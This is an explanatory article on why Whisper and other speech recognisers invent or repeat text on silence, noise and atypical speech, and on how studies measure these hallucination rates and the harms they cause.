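# Repeated and invented text from speech recognisers on unfamiliar audio, and whether memorised training data explains it

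## How does a speech recogniser turn sound into text, and what counts as a hallucination?

A speech recogniser is a model that turns audio into a written transcript. The technology is also called automatic speech recognition or speech-to-text. The most widely used open recogniser is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download and run. Several newer models are more accurate, but Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, reports that Whisper's large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as the nearest open rival.

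Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Researchers call this hallucination, and silence alone can cause it. In *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people reported getting "Thank you for watching!" from recordings with silent stretches, and one user noticed that all the invented lines read like a video transcript. Zolkepli ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 42 clips of plain room tone, which should give an empty transcript, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them.

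The resemblance to video captions suggests that the model may have memorised particular training transcripts in its weights and may reproduce them when there is nothing to transcribe. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of how a recogniser produces a transcript.

### From sound to text

Whisper works on windows of exactly 30 seconds, so the software first pads a five-second silent clip with 25 seconds of zeros. It then computes a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper by Radford, Kim and colleagues that introduced Whisper, describes a grid of 80 bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds, which makes 3,000 columns per window.

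The first half of the model, the encoder, turns this grid into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio, whether or not the window contains speech. In the large models, each vector is a list of 1,280 numbers.

The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript from those vectors one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws on the audio through cross-attention, which assigns a weight to every vector for each new token and takes the weighted average. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (Reid, 2023) showed how local this link is in the smallest Whisper model. When Reid replaced the first 50 vectors of a clip, which cover one second, with vectors from an empty input, the transcript lost its first two words, "hot ones", and kept the rest. But the weights always add up to one, so the decoder receives a weighted average of the vectors even when none of them describes speech.

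With *x* for the audio and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

Each factor is a probability distribution over the vocabulary for the next token, conditioned on the audio and the text so far. In the simplest setting, the software picks the most probable token. In other settings, it samples a token according to the probabilities or keeps several candidate transcripts in parallel. It adds the token to the text, computes the next distribution, and repeats until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The model has no later step that compares the finished sentence with the audio.

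For a longer recording, the software moves the window forward using timestamps that the decoder writes among the words. It can also give the decoder the previous window's text as context. Radford and colleagues trained the decoder with such context, hoping it would help with ambiguous audio, but they warn that a bad transcript in one window can make the transcripts of later windows worse.

### The training data and the token for silence

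OpenAI trained the 2022 models on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts also found online. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English translations. Automatic filters removed transcripts that looked machine-generated. Staff then inspected large sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that were incomplete or poorly aligned with the audio.

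Many of the training transcripts also included the speaker's name, which nobody had spoken. Early versions of Whisper therefore guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly. OpenAI removed this behaviour by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speakers' names.

Large-v3 was trained on a different mix of data. Its model card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, lists 1 million hours of web audio with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. Four fifths of the audio therefore had transcripts generated by large-v2, and any text it invented could have entered the training data unless OpenAI filtered it out. The faster turbo version is large-v3 with the decoder cut from 32 layers to 4 and some further training, according to its card, OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*.

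Some of the 2022 training windows contained no speech. OpenAI included these at a reduced rate and trained the decoder to output a no-speech token right after the marker that opens every transcript, and then stop. For windows with speech, the marker is followed instead by a token for the language, a token for the task (transcription or translation), and then the words.

Whisper has learnt to output a no-speech token for silence, but OpenAI's standard decoding code (maxmax20160403 hosts a copy as *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*) keeps that token out of the transcript. The code reads the token's probability once, at the opening marker, and the surrounding program can compare it with a threshold and discard the window. The decoder starts writing after language and task tokens that the software has supplied. If OpenAI applied its training format consistently, the only training windows without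 speech that continued past those tokens had a caption attached, such as a subtitle credit over music. The decoder would then have seen few or no examples of an empty transcript from that starting point.

By default, the code also forbids the end-of-text token as the first output. With time marks on, the decoder can write a time mark and then end, but with them off it has to write at least one token before ending. This may partly explain why large-v3 produced something, even if only a full stop, on every one of Zolkepli's silent clips.

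Silence and bare noise are out-of-distribution input, meaning audio unlike most of what a model trained on. Whisper can still transcribe some kinds of unfamiliar audio well. Radford and colleagues compared it with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The two made the same number of errors on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but Whisper made 55.2% fewer on average on other speech collections. Those collections all contained speech, so the result may not hold for silence or bare noise.

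### When the sound does not settle the word

The decoder's language prior is the probability it assigns to text before taking the audio into account. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues deliberately made this prior conflict with the audio. They synthesised 700 spoken sentences in which one word sounds like a more expected one, such as "white lice" in a context where "white rice" is more likely. Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of them.

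Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that after "a bowl of white" the prior gives "rice" a probability of 0.90 and "lice" 0.10, and that the speaker says "lice". Multiply each prior by how well the word fits the sound, then rescale so that the two results add up to one:

| How strongly the sound favours "lice" | Probability of "lice" | Probability of "rice" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recording, 20 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
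| Noisy recording, 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No usable sound, 1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the output is the prior. The same arithmetic applies to the silent clip. If "Thank" has a probability of 0.30 as the opening token and no other token has more, the software outputs it. Once "Thank" is part of the text so far, "you" becomes close to certain as the next token, so a slight lead at the first step is enough to produce a fluent phrase.

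Whisper uses one network to produce the final probabilities rather than computing these two quantities separately. Still, OpenAI gives a similar account on the large-v3 model card, where it hypothesises that the models combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. Reid's work supports this hypothesis. When the input was only padding and the first word was supplied by hand, the decoder's most probable next tokens followed common word pairs. But Glazer and colleagues found that part of the expectation is in the encoder. When they replaced parts of the encoder's activity with activity recorded on white noise, the model produced the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases where it had failed.

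The 1-to-1 row also depends on treating silence as an absence of evidence, although silence counts against every word in the vocabulary. A recogniser that had learnt this would give the end-of-text token nearly all the probability. The language prior therefore explains why the invented text is fluent, but not why silence doesn't stop the decoder or why the text so often thanks an audience.

Recognisers built on connectionist temporal classification (CTC) balance sound and expectation differently. They have no decoder of this kind. Instead, they label each short frame of audio with a letter or a blank, then merge repeats and delete the blanks. The basic version does not feed its earlier output back in, so a phrase it has already produced cannot lead it to repeat that phrase, and a run of blanks is an ordinary result.

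Recognisers at the other end use a large language model as the decoder. Qwen2-Audio joins Whisper's large-v3 encoder to a language model of about 7 billion parameters, and on the test sentences of Glazer and colleagues it wrote the expected word 251 times, compared with 153 for Whisper. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists failures particular to such systems: translating speech that should have stayed in its own language, carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, unsupported repetition, and dropping large parts of the speech. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), for example, attaches a Whisper encoder to a small language model and adds CTC components.

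### Hallucination, mishearing and loop

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a hallucination as a transcript that is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. In their example, the speaker says "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", and the output is a passage of dialogue about somebody called Annabel. A mishearing, by contrast, produces wrong words that sound like the right ones, as when "millimeter roughly" becomes "miller made her roughly". Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, define hallucination more narrowly, using the word only for coherent text that a model produces from audio without spoken words, such as silence, noise or music.

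In a loop, the output repeats a word or phrase more often than the speaker did. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, give the example "New York City City of New York City of New York" and count loops as hallucinations. Frieske and Shi do not, because a looping transcript often contains most of what the speaker said, plus a repeated fragment.

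Both have a point, since invention and repetition can occur separately or together. In *how to handle input audio files*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user reports that white noise produced "Takk for watching!" and then a recipe that listed a spoonful of baking soda about ten times. All of this text was invented, and most of it was also a loop. A loop that starts from a correctly transcribed phrase, however, is not evidence that the model has memorised anything.

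The standard measure of accuracy ignores all these distinctions. Word error rate (WER) counts the words that the recogniser substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*), and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (*N*):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) lists word error rates next to human judgements. In one example, Whisper large-v3 turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", which people judged to be a hallucination. Its word error rate is 100%, from two substitutions and one deletion over three words. The mishearing "rips oceans jump her" would have scored worse, at 133%, because it has three substitutions and one insertion, even though a reader could still recover the original from it.

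The WER can exceed 100% because it also counts inserted words. Another model in the same comparison turned "it can't be done" into "I'm going to start with the first one." With the contractions written out, the model produced nine wrong words for a five-word sentence, a WER of 180%.

Averaging over a test set hides even more. In a set of 100 ten-word clips, one recogniser might mishear one word in each of ten clips, while another transcribes 99 clips perfectly and replaces the last with an invented ten-word sentence. Both have a word error rate of 1%, but only the second attributes a whole sentence to someone who never said it.

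The formula does not work for non-speech audio because *N* is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) counts any text produced from such audio as hallucinated, since the correct transcript is empty, so nobody has to judge what the text means. Researchers can then report a hallucination rate, the share of clips for which the model outputs text. They still have to decide whether a lone full stop counts as text. On Zolkepli's silent clips, counting it raises the rate for large-v3 from 61.9% to 100%.

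## What does Whisper write when there is no speech to transcribe?

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 sound files that contained no speech. They set the language to English and the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing with some randomness. They ignored transcripts that contained only punctuation. The model still wrote words for 40.3% of the files, and 9.1% of those transcripts were loops.

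### Stock phrases and one-off sentences

Two phrases dominated the output. The model produced 41,231 different transcripts, but only 1,270 of them appeared more than once. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Invented transcript | Share of the total | Approximate number of files |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% | 30,000 |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% | 12,500 |
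| The other 1,268 that recurred | 32% | 39,000 |
| The 39,961 that appeared once | 33% | 40,000 |

"Thank you" is weak evidence of memorisation. People say it all the time, so a decoder that had only learnt which words are common could produce it. "Thanks for watching" is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone says it except at the end of a video. But presenters say it aloud, so Whisper could have learnt it from accurate transcripts as well as from faulty captions.

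The transcripts that appeared only once look different. Zolkepli merged the list from Barański and colleagues with other public lists into a lexicon of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Of the 39,476 entries that Zolkepli considered turning into synthetic speech, 35,594 appeared only once, and 27,974 of those were at least five words long. One contains "this vehicle s got 72 00 miles on it". That sounds like somebody describing a car in a video, so the clip may have contained unlabelled speech. If that happened often, some of the transcripts behind the 40.3% were at least partly correct.

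Other outputs have some connection with the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* gives examples from several collections of everyday noises. A barking dog produced "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn produced "the train is coming up". "Meow meow" was among the frequent outputs. In these cases the audio evidently influenced the words, which a language prior alone would not explain. But a jackhammer produced "thank you", frying food produced "you" and a rooster produced "i'm the best", none of which has an obvious link to the sound.

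### The length of the clip

Barański and colleagues also varied the duration. Large-v3 wrote text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips.

The dip at ten seconds may not appear with other sounds. The ten-second figure comes from 200 files, and chance could move it by four or five percentage points in either direction. But in the main experiment, ten-second clips from AudioSet, a large collection of sounds from YouTube, gave a rate of about 41%. That difference is too large to be chance, so the low figure is probably due largely to the particular sounds in the 200 files.

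When the researchers cut the same sound to different lengths, Whisper usually wrote a different text for each length. Padding may explain this. Whisper fills the unused part of its thirty-second window with zeros, so a one-second clip accounts for only 50 of the encoder's 1,500 vectors, while a thirty-second clip needs no padding. The decoder therefore averages over a different mixture of sound and padding at each length, and a small change in that mixture can make a different first token the most likely.

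This result counts against one simple version of the memorisation idea, in which Whisper stored a caption together with one particular sound. If it had, a longer cut of the same sound should usually produce the same caption. The result fits better with a stock of phrases that many unrelated sounds can trigger.

### Silence, music and other sounds

Zolkepli's benchmark separates the kinds of non-speech audio and compares three OpenAI models. The 42 silent clips combine six levels of background noise with seven durations. Another 600 clips contain music from the Free Music Archive. The remaining 1,168 come from FSD50K, a collection of human-labelled sound recordings, from which Zolkepli kept only those whose labels ruled out a voice. The software did not set a language, so each model detected one from the audio. The software always took the most probable token and never retried a clip at a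 higher temperature.

The table gives the share of clips for which each model wrote at least one word.

| Sound | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Silence was the easiest case for all three models. Each clip in that row is worth 2.4 percentage points, so large-v3 and turbo differ by a single clip, but the gap between silence and the other rows is much larger. Some of the music may contain singing, because the archive's labels do not establish whether a track has vocals. The last row is therefore the safer guide to how the models handle sounds other than silence.

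Large-v2 wrote words more often than large-v3 on every kind of sound, even though large-v3 learnt mostly from transcripts that large-v2 had written. If those transcripts contained invented text, it did not make large-v3 worse than large-v2 on this test.

Turbo has a much shallower decoder than large-v3, yet it wrote words almost as often on silence and music, so the failure evidently doesn't require a deep decoder. Turbo was also trained further, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoder depth.

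The versions may also differ in what they write. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tried several ways of running Whisper on ten clips of silence and background noise. OpenAI's hosted service, Whisper-1, wrote text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Large-v3, run on the researchers' own servers, produced output for six clips, each time only a full stop or "so". OpenAI described the model behind Whisper-1 as large-v2 at the launch in 2023, but does not say which model the service runs now. If it still runs large-v2, the caption-like phrase came from the older model. Ten clips are too few to establish a general difference.

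OpenAI's newer streaming service, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, returned no text for any of the ten. Its model may have learnt to output nothing when there is no speech, or the service may filter out non-speech audio before the model receives it.

### Real clips that had already caused a failure

Zolkepli also reports results on 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector, a small separate model that marks where speech occurs, found none. Large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of them, and large-v2 and turbo did so for nearly all.

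For large-v3, this figure mostly reflects how Zolkepli chose the clips. The project searched large audio collections with large-v3 and kept a clip if the model looped, or if it wrote words where the detector found no speech. The results for large-v2 and turbo are more informative, because they show that sounds that made one version of Whisper fail nearly always made the others fail too.

The search itself gives a less selective figure. Zolkepli kept 54.7% of the 8,000 AudioSet clips that large-v3 processed. Some of those clips contained speech and were less likely to qualify, so the rate among clips without speech was probably higher.

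The detector could also have missed speech in some clips. Zolkepli used Silero, a widely used voice activity detector. Mansoor and colleagues found that, at its default setting, Silero recognised only 37% of short stretches of whispered speech as speech. Some of the 4,421 recordings may therefore contain faint voices, for which Whisper should produce text.

For these recordings, 53.6% of large-v3's transcripts and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched an entry in the phrase lexicon. On clips from the same source that contained speech, only about 18% to 22% matched. Stock phrases are thus much more common when nobody is speaking. Barański and colleagues found the same, but the two findings are not fully independent. About three quarters of the lexicon is text that Whisper wrote in their experiments, and both projects drew on AudioSet, so they may have used some of the same clips.

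### Silence or noise around real speech

Whisper can invent text even when the audio contains speech. Barański and colleagues added silence or noise to speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and found that this could cause hallucinations.

A short stretch of room tone seems to do little harm by itself. Zolkepli used synthetic voices to speak phrases from the lexicon in 83 languages, which gave 6,267 test clips. In this test, "thank you for watching" was a correct transcript if the voice had said it. Large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the phrases from the bare clips and 68.5% when two seconds of room tone were added before and after each phrase. The share of transcripts more than twice as long as the phrase rose from 0.2% to 0.4%.

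Zolkepli used large-v3 to select these synthetic clips, so the recovery rates overstate its accuracy. The comparison is still useful because each phrase appears with and without the added room tone. It suggests that the decoder can usually transcribe a clear voice correctly when the surrounding quiet lasts only a few seconds. Longer gaps and louder noise could have a stronger effect.

Whisper can also replace all of the speech in a recording with a stock phrase. Mansoor and colleagues found that large-v3 wrote phrases such as "Muchas gracias." ("Thank you very much.") in this way for two short Spanish recordings out of a set of 20.

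### Why the published rates differ

In these studies, Whisper's overall hallucination rate on non-speech audio ranges from about 31% to 100%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* reports the lowest rate, 31.31%, averaged over three model sizes and three sound collections. The individual results in that average range from 12.3% for the small model on city noise to 76.1% for large-v3 on the same clips. Large-v3 alone averaged 47.2%.

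Reported hallucination rates vary widely even when researchers test the same model on the same sounds. UrbanSound8K is a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, such as air conditioners and street music, each up to four seconds long. One team reports that large-v3 hallucinated on 76% of the clips, and another reports 95% to 96%. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.97%.

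Much of that difference comes from decoding safeguards, the rules by which the software throws away a suspicious transcript. Radford and colleagues found that the probability of the no-speech token was not reliable enough by itself to identify a window without speech. They combined it with the average log-probability of the transcript, a measure of how confident the model was in the tokens it chose. With *p* for the no-speech probability and *n* for the number of tokens, OpenAI's software discards a window only if both conditions hold:

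$$p > 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x) < -1$$

An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Suppose that a noisy clip has a no-speech probability of 0.8, and that the decoder writes "Thank you." with probabilities of 0.30 for "Thank", 0.95 for "you" and 0.90 for the full stop. The logarithms are −1.20, −0.05 and −0.11, and their average is −0.45. This is above −1, so Whisper keeps the transcript despite the high no-speech probability. The first word had a low probability, but the predictable tokens after it raised the average. The second condition keeps real speech when the no-speech probability is wrongly high, but it also keeps fluent stock phrases.

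The three studies of UrbanSound8K treat such a clip differently. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* describes a procedure that rejects a clip on the no-speech probability alone, so this clip would not count as a hallucination. Aparin and colleagues would count it, because they include every clip that the two-part rule fails to reject. Wang and colleagues count any transcript that is not empty. The three results, from 76% to 99.97%, fall in the order one would expect from these definitions.

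The exact threshold also matters. When the first of these teams raised the limit on the no-speech probability from 0.6 to 0.9, so that the software rejected fewer clips, the average rate for large-v3 rose from 47.2% to 72.4%. On FSD50K, raising it to just 0.7 nearly doubled the rate, from 21.4% to 40.2%. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the average by just over one percentage point.

The table puts the main results for large-v3 together. ESC-50 is a collection of environmental sounds and WHAM! a collection of background noise.

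| Study | Sounds | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 non-speech files | Words, with the language set to English | 40.3% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | FSD50K | Any text, unless the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 | 21.4% |
| | ESC-50 | Same | 44.3% |
| | UrbanSound8K | Same | 76.1% |
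| Mansoor and colleagues | Silence and background noise | Any text, including a full stop | 6 of 10 clips |
| Zolkepli | Silence | Words, with no language set | 61.9% |
| | FSD50K, voice-free clips | Same | 89.9% |
| | Music | Same | 97.0% |
| | All three of these sets | Any text, including a full stop | 100% |
| Aparin and colleagues | FSD50K | Any clip that the two-part rule keeps | 75% |
| | WHAM! | Same | 92% |
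| | UrbanSound8K | Same | 95–96% |
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any text, including a full stop | 99.97% |

Counting a lone full stop as invented text raises the rate much less on other sounds than on silence. In Zolkepli's tests it adds 10 percentage points for large-v3 on the FSD50K sounds and 3 on music. Lone full stops can't explain most of Wang and colleagues' result either, since large-v3 wrote the word "so" for 55.2% of their clips. Only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. A stray "so" is a much smaller problem for somebody reading a call transcript than an invented sentence, but both count equally towards the 99.97%. Ignoring transcripts of five tokens or fewer, however, would probably also leave out "Thank you for watching.", which is four common words and a full stop.

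The language setting affects which phrases appear. Setting it to English, as Barański and colleagues did, steers the model towards English phrases. If the model has to detect the language from noise, it may select another one. Zolkepli's examples include the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay "terima kasih kerana menonton" ("thank you for watching"). The setting's effect on how often Whisper writes words is less clear. Zolkepli's rates for words are far above the 40.3% reported by Barański and colleagues, but the two projects also used different sounds, so language may not be the only cause of the gap.

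Much of the variation comes from the sounds, and which sounds are worst depends on the model. Aparin and colleagues found that large-v3 did worse on UrbanSound8K than on FSD50K, while the small version of Whisper did worse on FSD50K (82%) than on UrbanSound8K (67%). A larger model is therefore not consistently safer or more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues also ran a CTC recogniser, Conformer-CTC, on the UrbanSound8K clips, and it produced text for 13.52% of them. City noise alone therefore does not make every recogniser produce text for nearly every clip. But Conformer-CTC differs from Whisper in both training data and design, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains why it produces text less often.

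## How often does invented text reach transcripts of real recordings, and what harm does it do?

Most recordings that people transcribe contain speech, and Whisper invents text in them far less often than in clips of silence or noise. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran thousands of recorded interview segments through OpenAI's hosted version of the model in spring 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

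### The AphasiaBank interviews

The interviews came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech from people with aphasia and from a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. In the recordings, people talk about their lives, describe pictures or retell stories such as Cinderella. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English from 437 speakers into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. The archive licenses its recordings for research only, so they were probably not in Whisper's training data.

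The researchers transcribed every segment twice, in April and May, because they expected invented text to differ between runs. In one segment, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with "Take the bread and add butter", but one continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) also reports different invented text from two runs with the same settings.

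Software picked out the segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the speaker had said. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4% of the total). In 125 of these, both transcripts contained invented text, so it appeared in 312 of about 26,300 transcripts (1.2%).

This method misses invented text that comes out the same both times. A stock phrase such as "thank you for watching" is more likely to come out the same than a long, less formulaic sentence, so the study may undercount the outputs that look most like memorised captions.

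The researchers sorted the 312 transcripts by content and found at least one of three kinds of harmful material in 38% of them.

| Harmful content | Share of the 312 | What the speaker was saying | Part of what Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A boy was going to take an umbrella | "he killed a number of people" |
| Made-up names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A rescuer might be coming | "at least one worker who sustained critical shock" |
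| False authority, such as a presenter's phrases or website links | 8% | Cinderella danced with the prince | "Thank you for watching!" |

The 38% is about 119 transcripts, or one in every 220 the researchers produced. They made these transcripts themselves from archived interviews, so the figure measures how much of the text could do harm, not how many people it hurt.

Only 8% of the instances of invented text fell into the category that includes video phrases. Many of the published examples stay on the speaker's subject, as the recipe did. A language prior would produce such text, but a caption memorised whole would rarely fit the preceding sentence so well.

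### Do long pauses explain the difference between speakers?

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The difference remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics (1.8% against 1.1%).

They suspected that long pauses caused the invented text, because a pause leaves the decoder with background noise instead of speech. A voice activity detector found no voice in 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. But within each group, the segments with invented text had only slightly more non-vocal time than the others, averaging 42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the control group.

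The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a hallucination when the others stay the same. The coefficient for the non-vocal share was 0.951. Moving from the control group's average share to that of speakers with aphasia therefore multiplies the odds by

$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28$$

Aphasia itself multiplied the odds by a further 1.44, although that estimate was not significant at the usual 5% level. Every ten additional spoken words raised the odds by about 75%, possibly because a longer segment has more chances for an error.

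Pauses therefore seem to explain only part of the difference. In the preprint of the study, Koenecke and colleagues also matched segments on pauses and speaking speed, and the gap remained. It was roughly 2% against 0.6%, if the printed values of 0.02% and 0.006% are proportions. They can hardly be percentages, since 0.02% of the 2,352 matched segments would be less than one segment.

### Newer versions and other recognisers

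When Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper on the 187 faulty segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Chance can't explain so large a drop, because 125 of the segments had failed twice that spring. The researchers credit an update in late November. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new case of invented text.

Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, made a similar comparison with 2,621 three-second podcast clips, most of them from people who stutter. Large-v2 invented text in 14% of the stuttered clips and 3.3% of the fluent ones. The rates for large-v3 were 2.9% and 0.9%. Both models invented text most often when the speaker repeated a sound, as in "j-j-just" (22.6% for large-v2 and 6.9% for large-v3). Pauses therefore cannot be the only trigger, since a repeated sound is not a silent gap.

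The two versions also invented different kinds of text. Large-v2 often wrote "thank you", "bye bye" or a block of unrelated text, while large-v3 tended to add a word or two that completed the sentence. Both sometimes transcribed stuttering as animal noises or babble, such as "oink oink oink". Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, classify this as a separate, degrading kind of harm.

Part of the improvement may come from differences in how the two models were tested. Sridhar and Wu ran large-v2 through OpenAI's service and large-v3 through Hugging Face, and their screening relied partly on differences between two runs. If the Hugging Face setup gave more repeatable output, the screening would have missed more of large-v3's invented text.

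Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that hallucination was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and the other services might fail on different ones. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared the same five companies and OpenAI on transcripts from October 2023. Every service, including OpenAI's, had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for speakers without it.

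*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later found invented text from other recognisers too. It tested four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on recordings of company earnings calls. Paid annotators checked 3,611 clips, which were chosen because the models disagreed strongly on them, and marked any text that had no phonetic basis in the audio. All seven models invented text, at rates from 21.4% of these clips for CrisperWhisper, a modified large-v2, to 43.8% for large-v2 itself. The rates for NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeet models were between 30% and 34%.

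These rates are high because the researchers looked for difficult clips. Large-v3 invented text in 858 of the selected clips, and the collection contains 57,390 clips, so the model's rate across the whole collection is at least 1.5%.

On average, a model's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of all its inventions. "You", "okay", "thank you" and "ahead" were common, and "question" appeared on every model's list. People on earnings calls often say "go ahead" and "next question", so a decoder may have been completing a phrase that the clip cut short, which it could do without having memorised a caption.

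### Why speech collections hide the problem

Zolkepli's search for failures kept more than half of the AudioSet clips it processed. It also covered 8,000 clips from each of six speech collections. As before, a clip counted as a failure if large-v3 looped, with at least six repeated tokens in a row, or wrote words where the detector found no speech.

| Collection | Type of audio | Clips kept | Rate |
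|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube sounds, much background noise | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
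| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

GigaSpeech and AudioSet both draw on YouTube, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than 130. Zolkepli attributes this to segmentation. Speech dataset makers cut long recordings into clips that match the transcript and discard the rest. If a podcast opens with 30 seconds of music, GigaSpeech has no clip of that music, but Whisper receives a full window of it when somebody uploads the whole episode.

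Segmentation is probably only part of the explanation, because AudioSet also contains many sounds that would never appear in a podcast. Still, a recogniser can get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark of neatly cut speech without being tested on the gaps between stretches of speech.

The search also undercounts failures in clips that contain speech, because it can detect a long loop but usually misses an invented sentence next to a real one. This helps explain why it found failures in only 0.39% of the earnings-call clips, while the human annotations of calls from the same collection imply a rate of at least 1.5%.

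### Accents, noise and unfamiliar speech

Atwany and colleagues tested whether recognisers hallucinate more as speech becomes less familiar. They ran 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each collection and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, to compare each output with the correct transcript. Their hallucination error rate is the share of clips for which GPT-4o mini classed the output as a hallucination.

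They took LibriSpeech, the collection of read audiobooks, as the familiar case. To measure how far another collection lies from it, they compared the average internal activations that the two produce in each layer of a model:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}]\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, and the two averages are of the activations in layer *l* for LibriSpeech (*s*) and the other collection (*t*). The correlation between this distance and the rise in the hallucination error rate was 0.91. The results for large-v3 show how large the rise was.

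| Audio | Word error rate | Hallucination error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| LibriSpeech with noise | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| English in many accents (GLOBE) | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Speech with noise designed to mislead recognisers | 33.3% | 49.8% |

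Mild noise barely changed the hallucination rate, but the rate for accented speech was eight times that for LibriSpeech. Small models had much higher rates on the same accented clips, with the smallest Whisper model reaching 50.6%.

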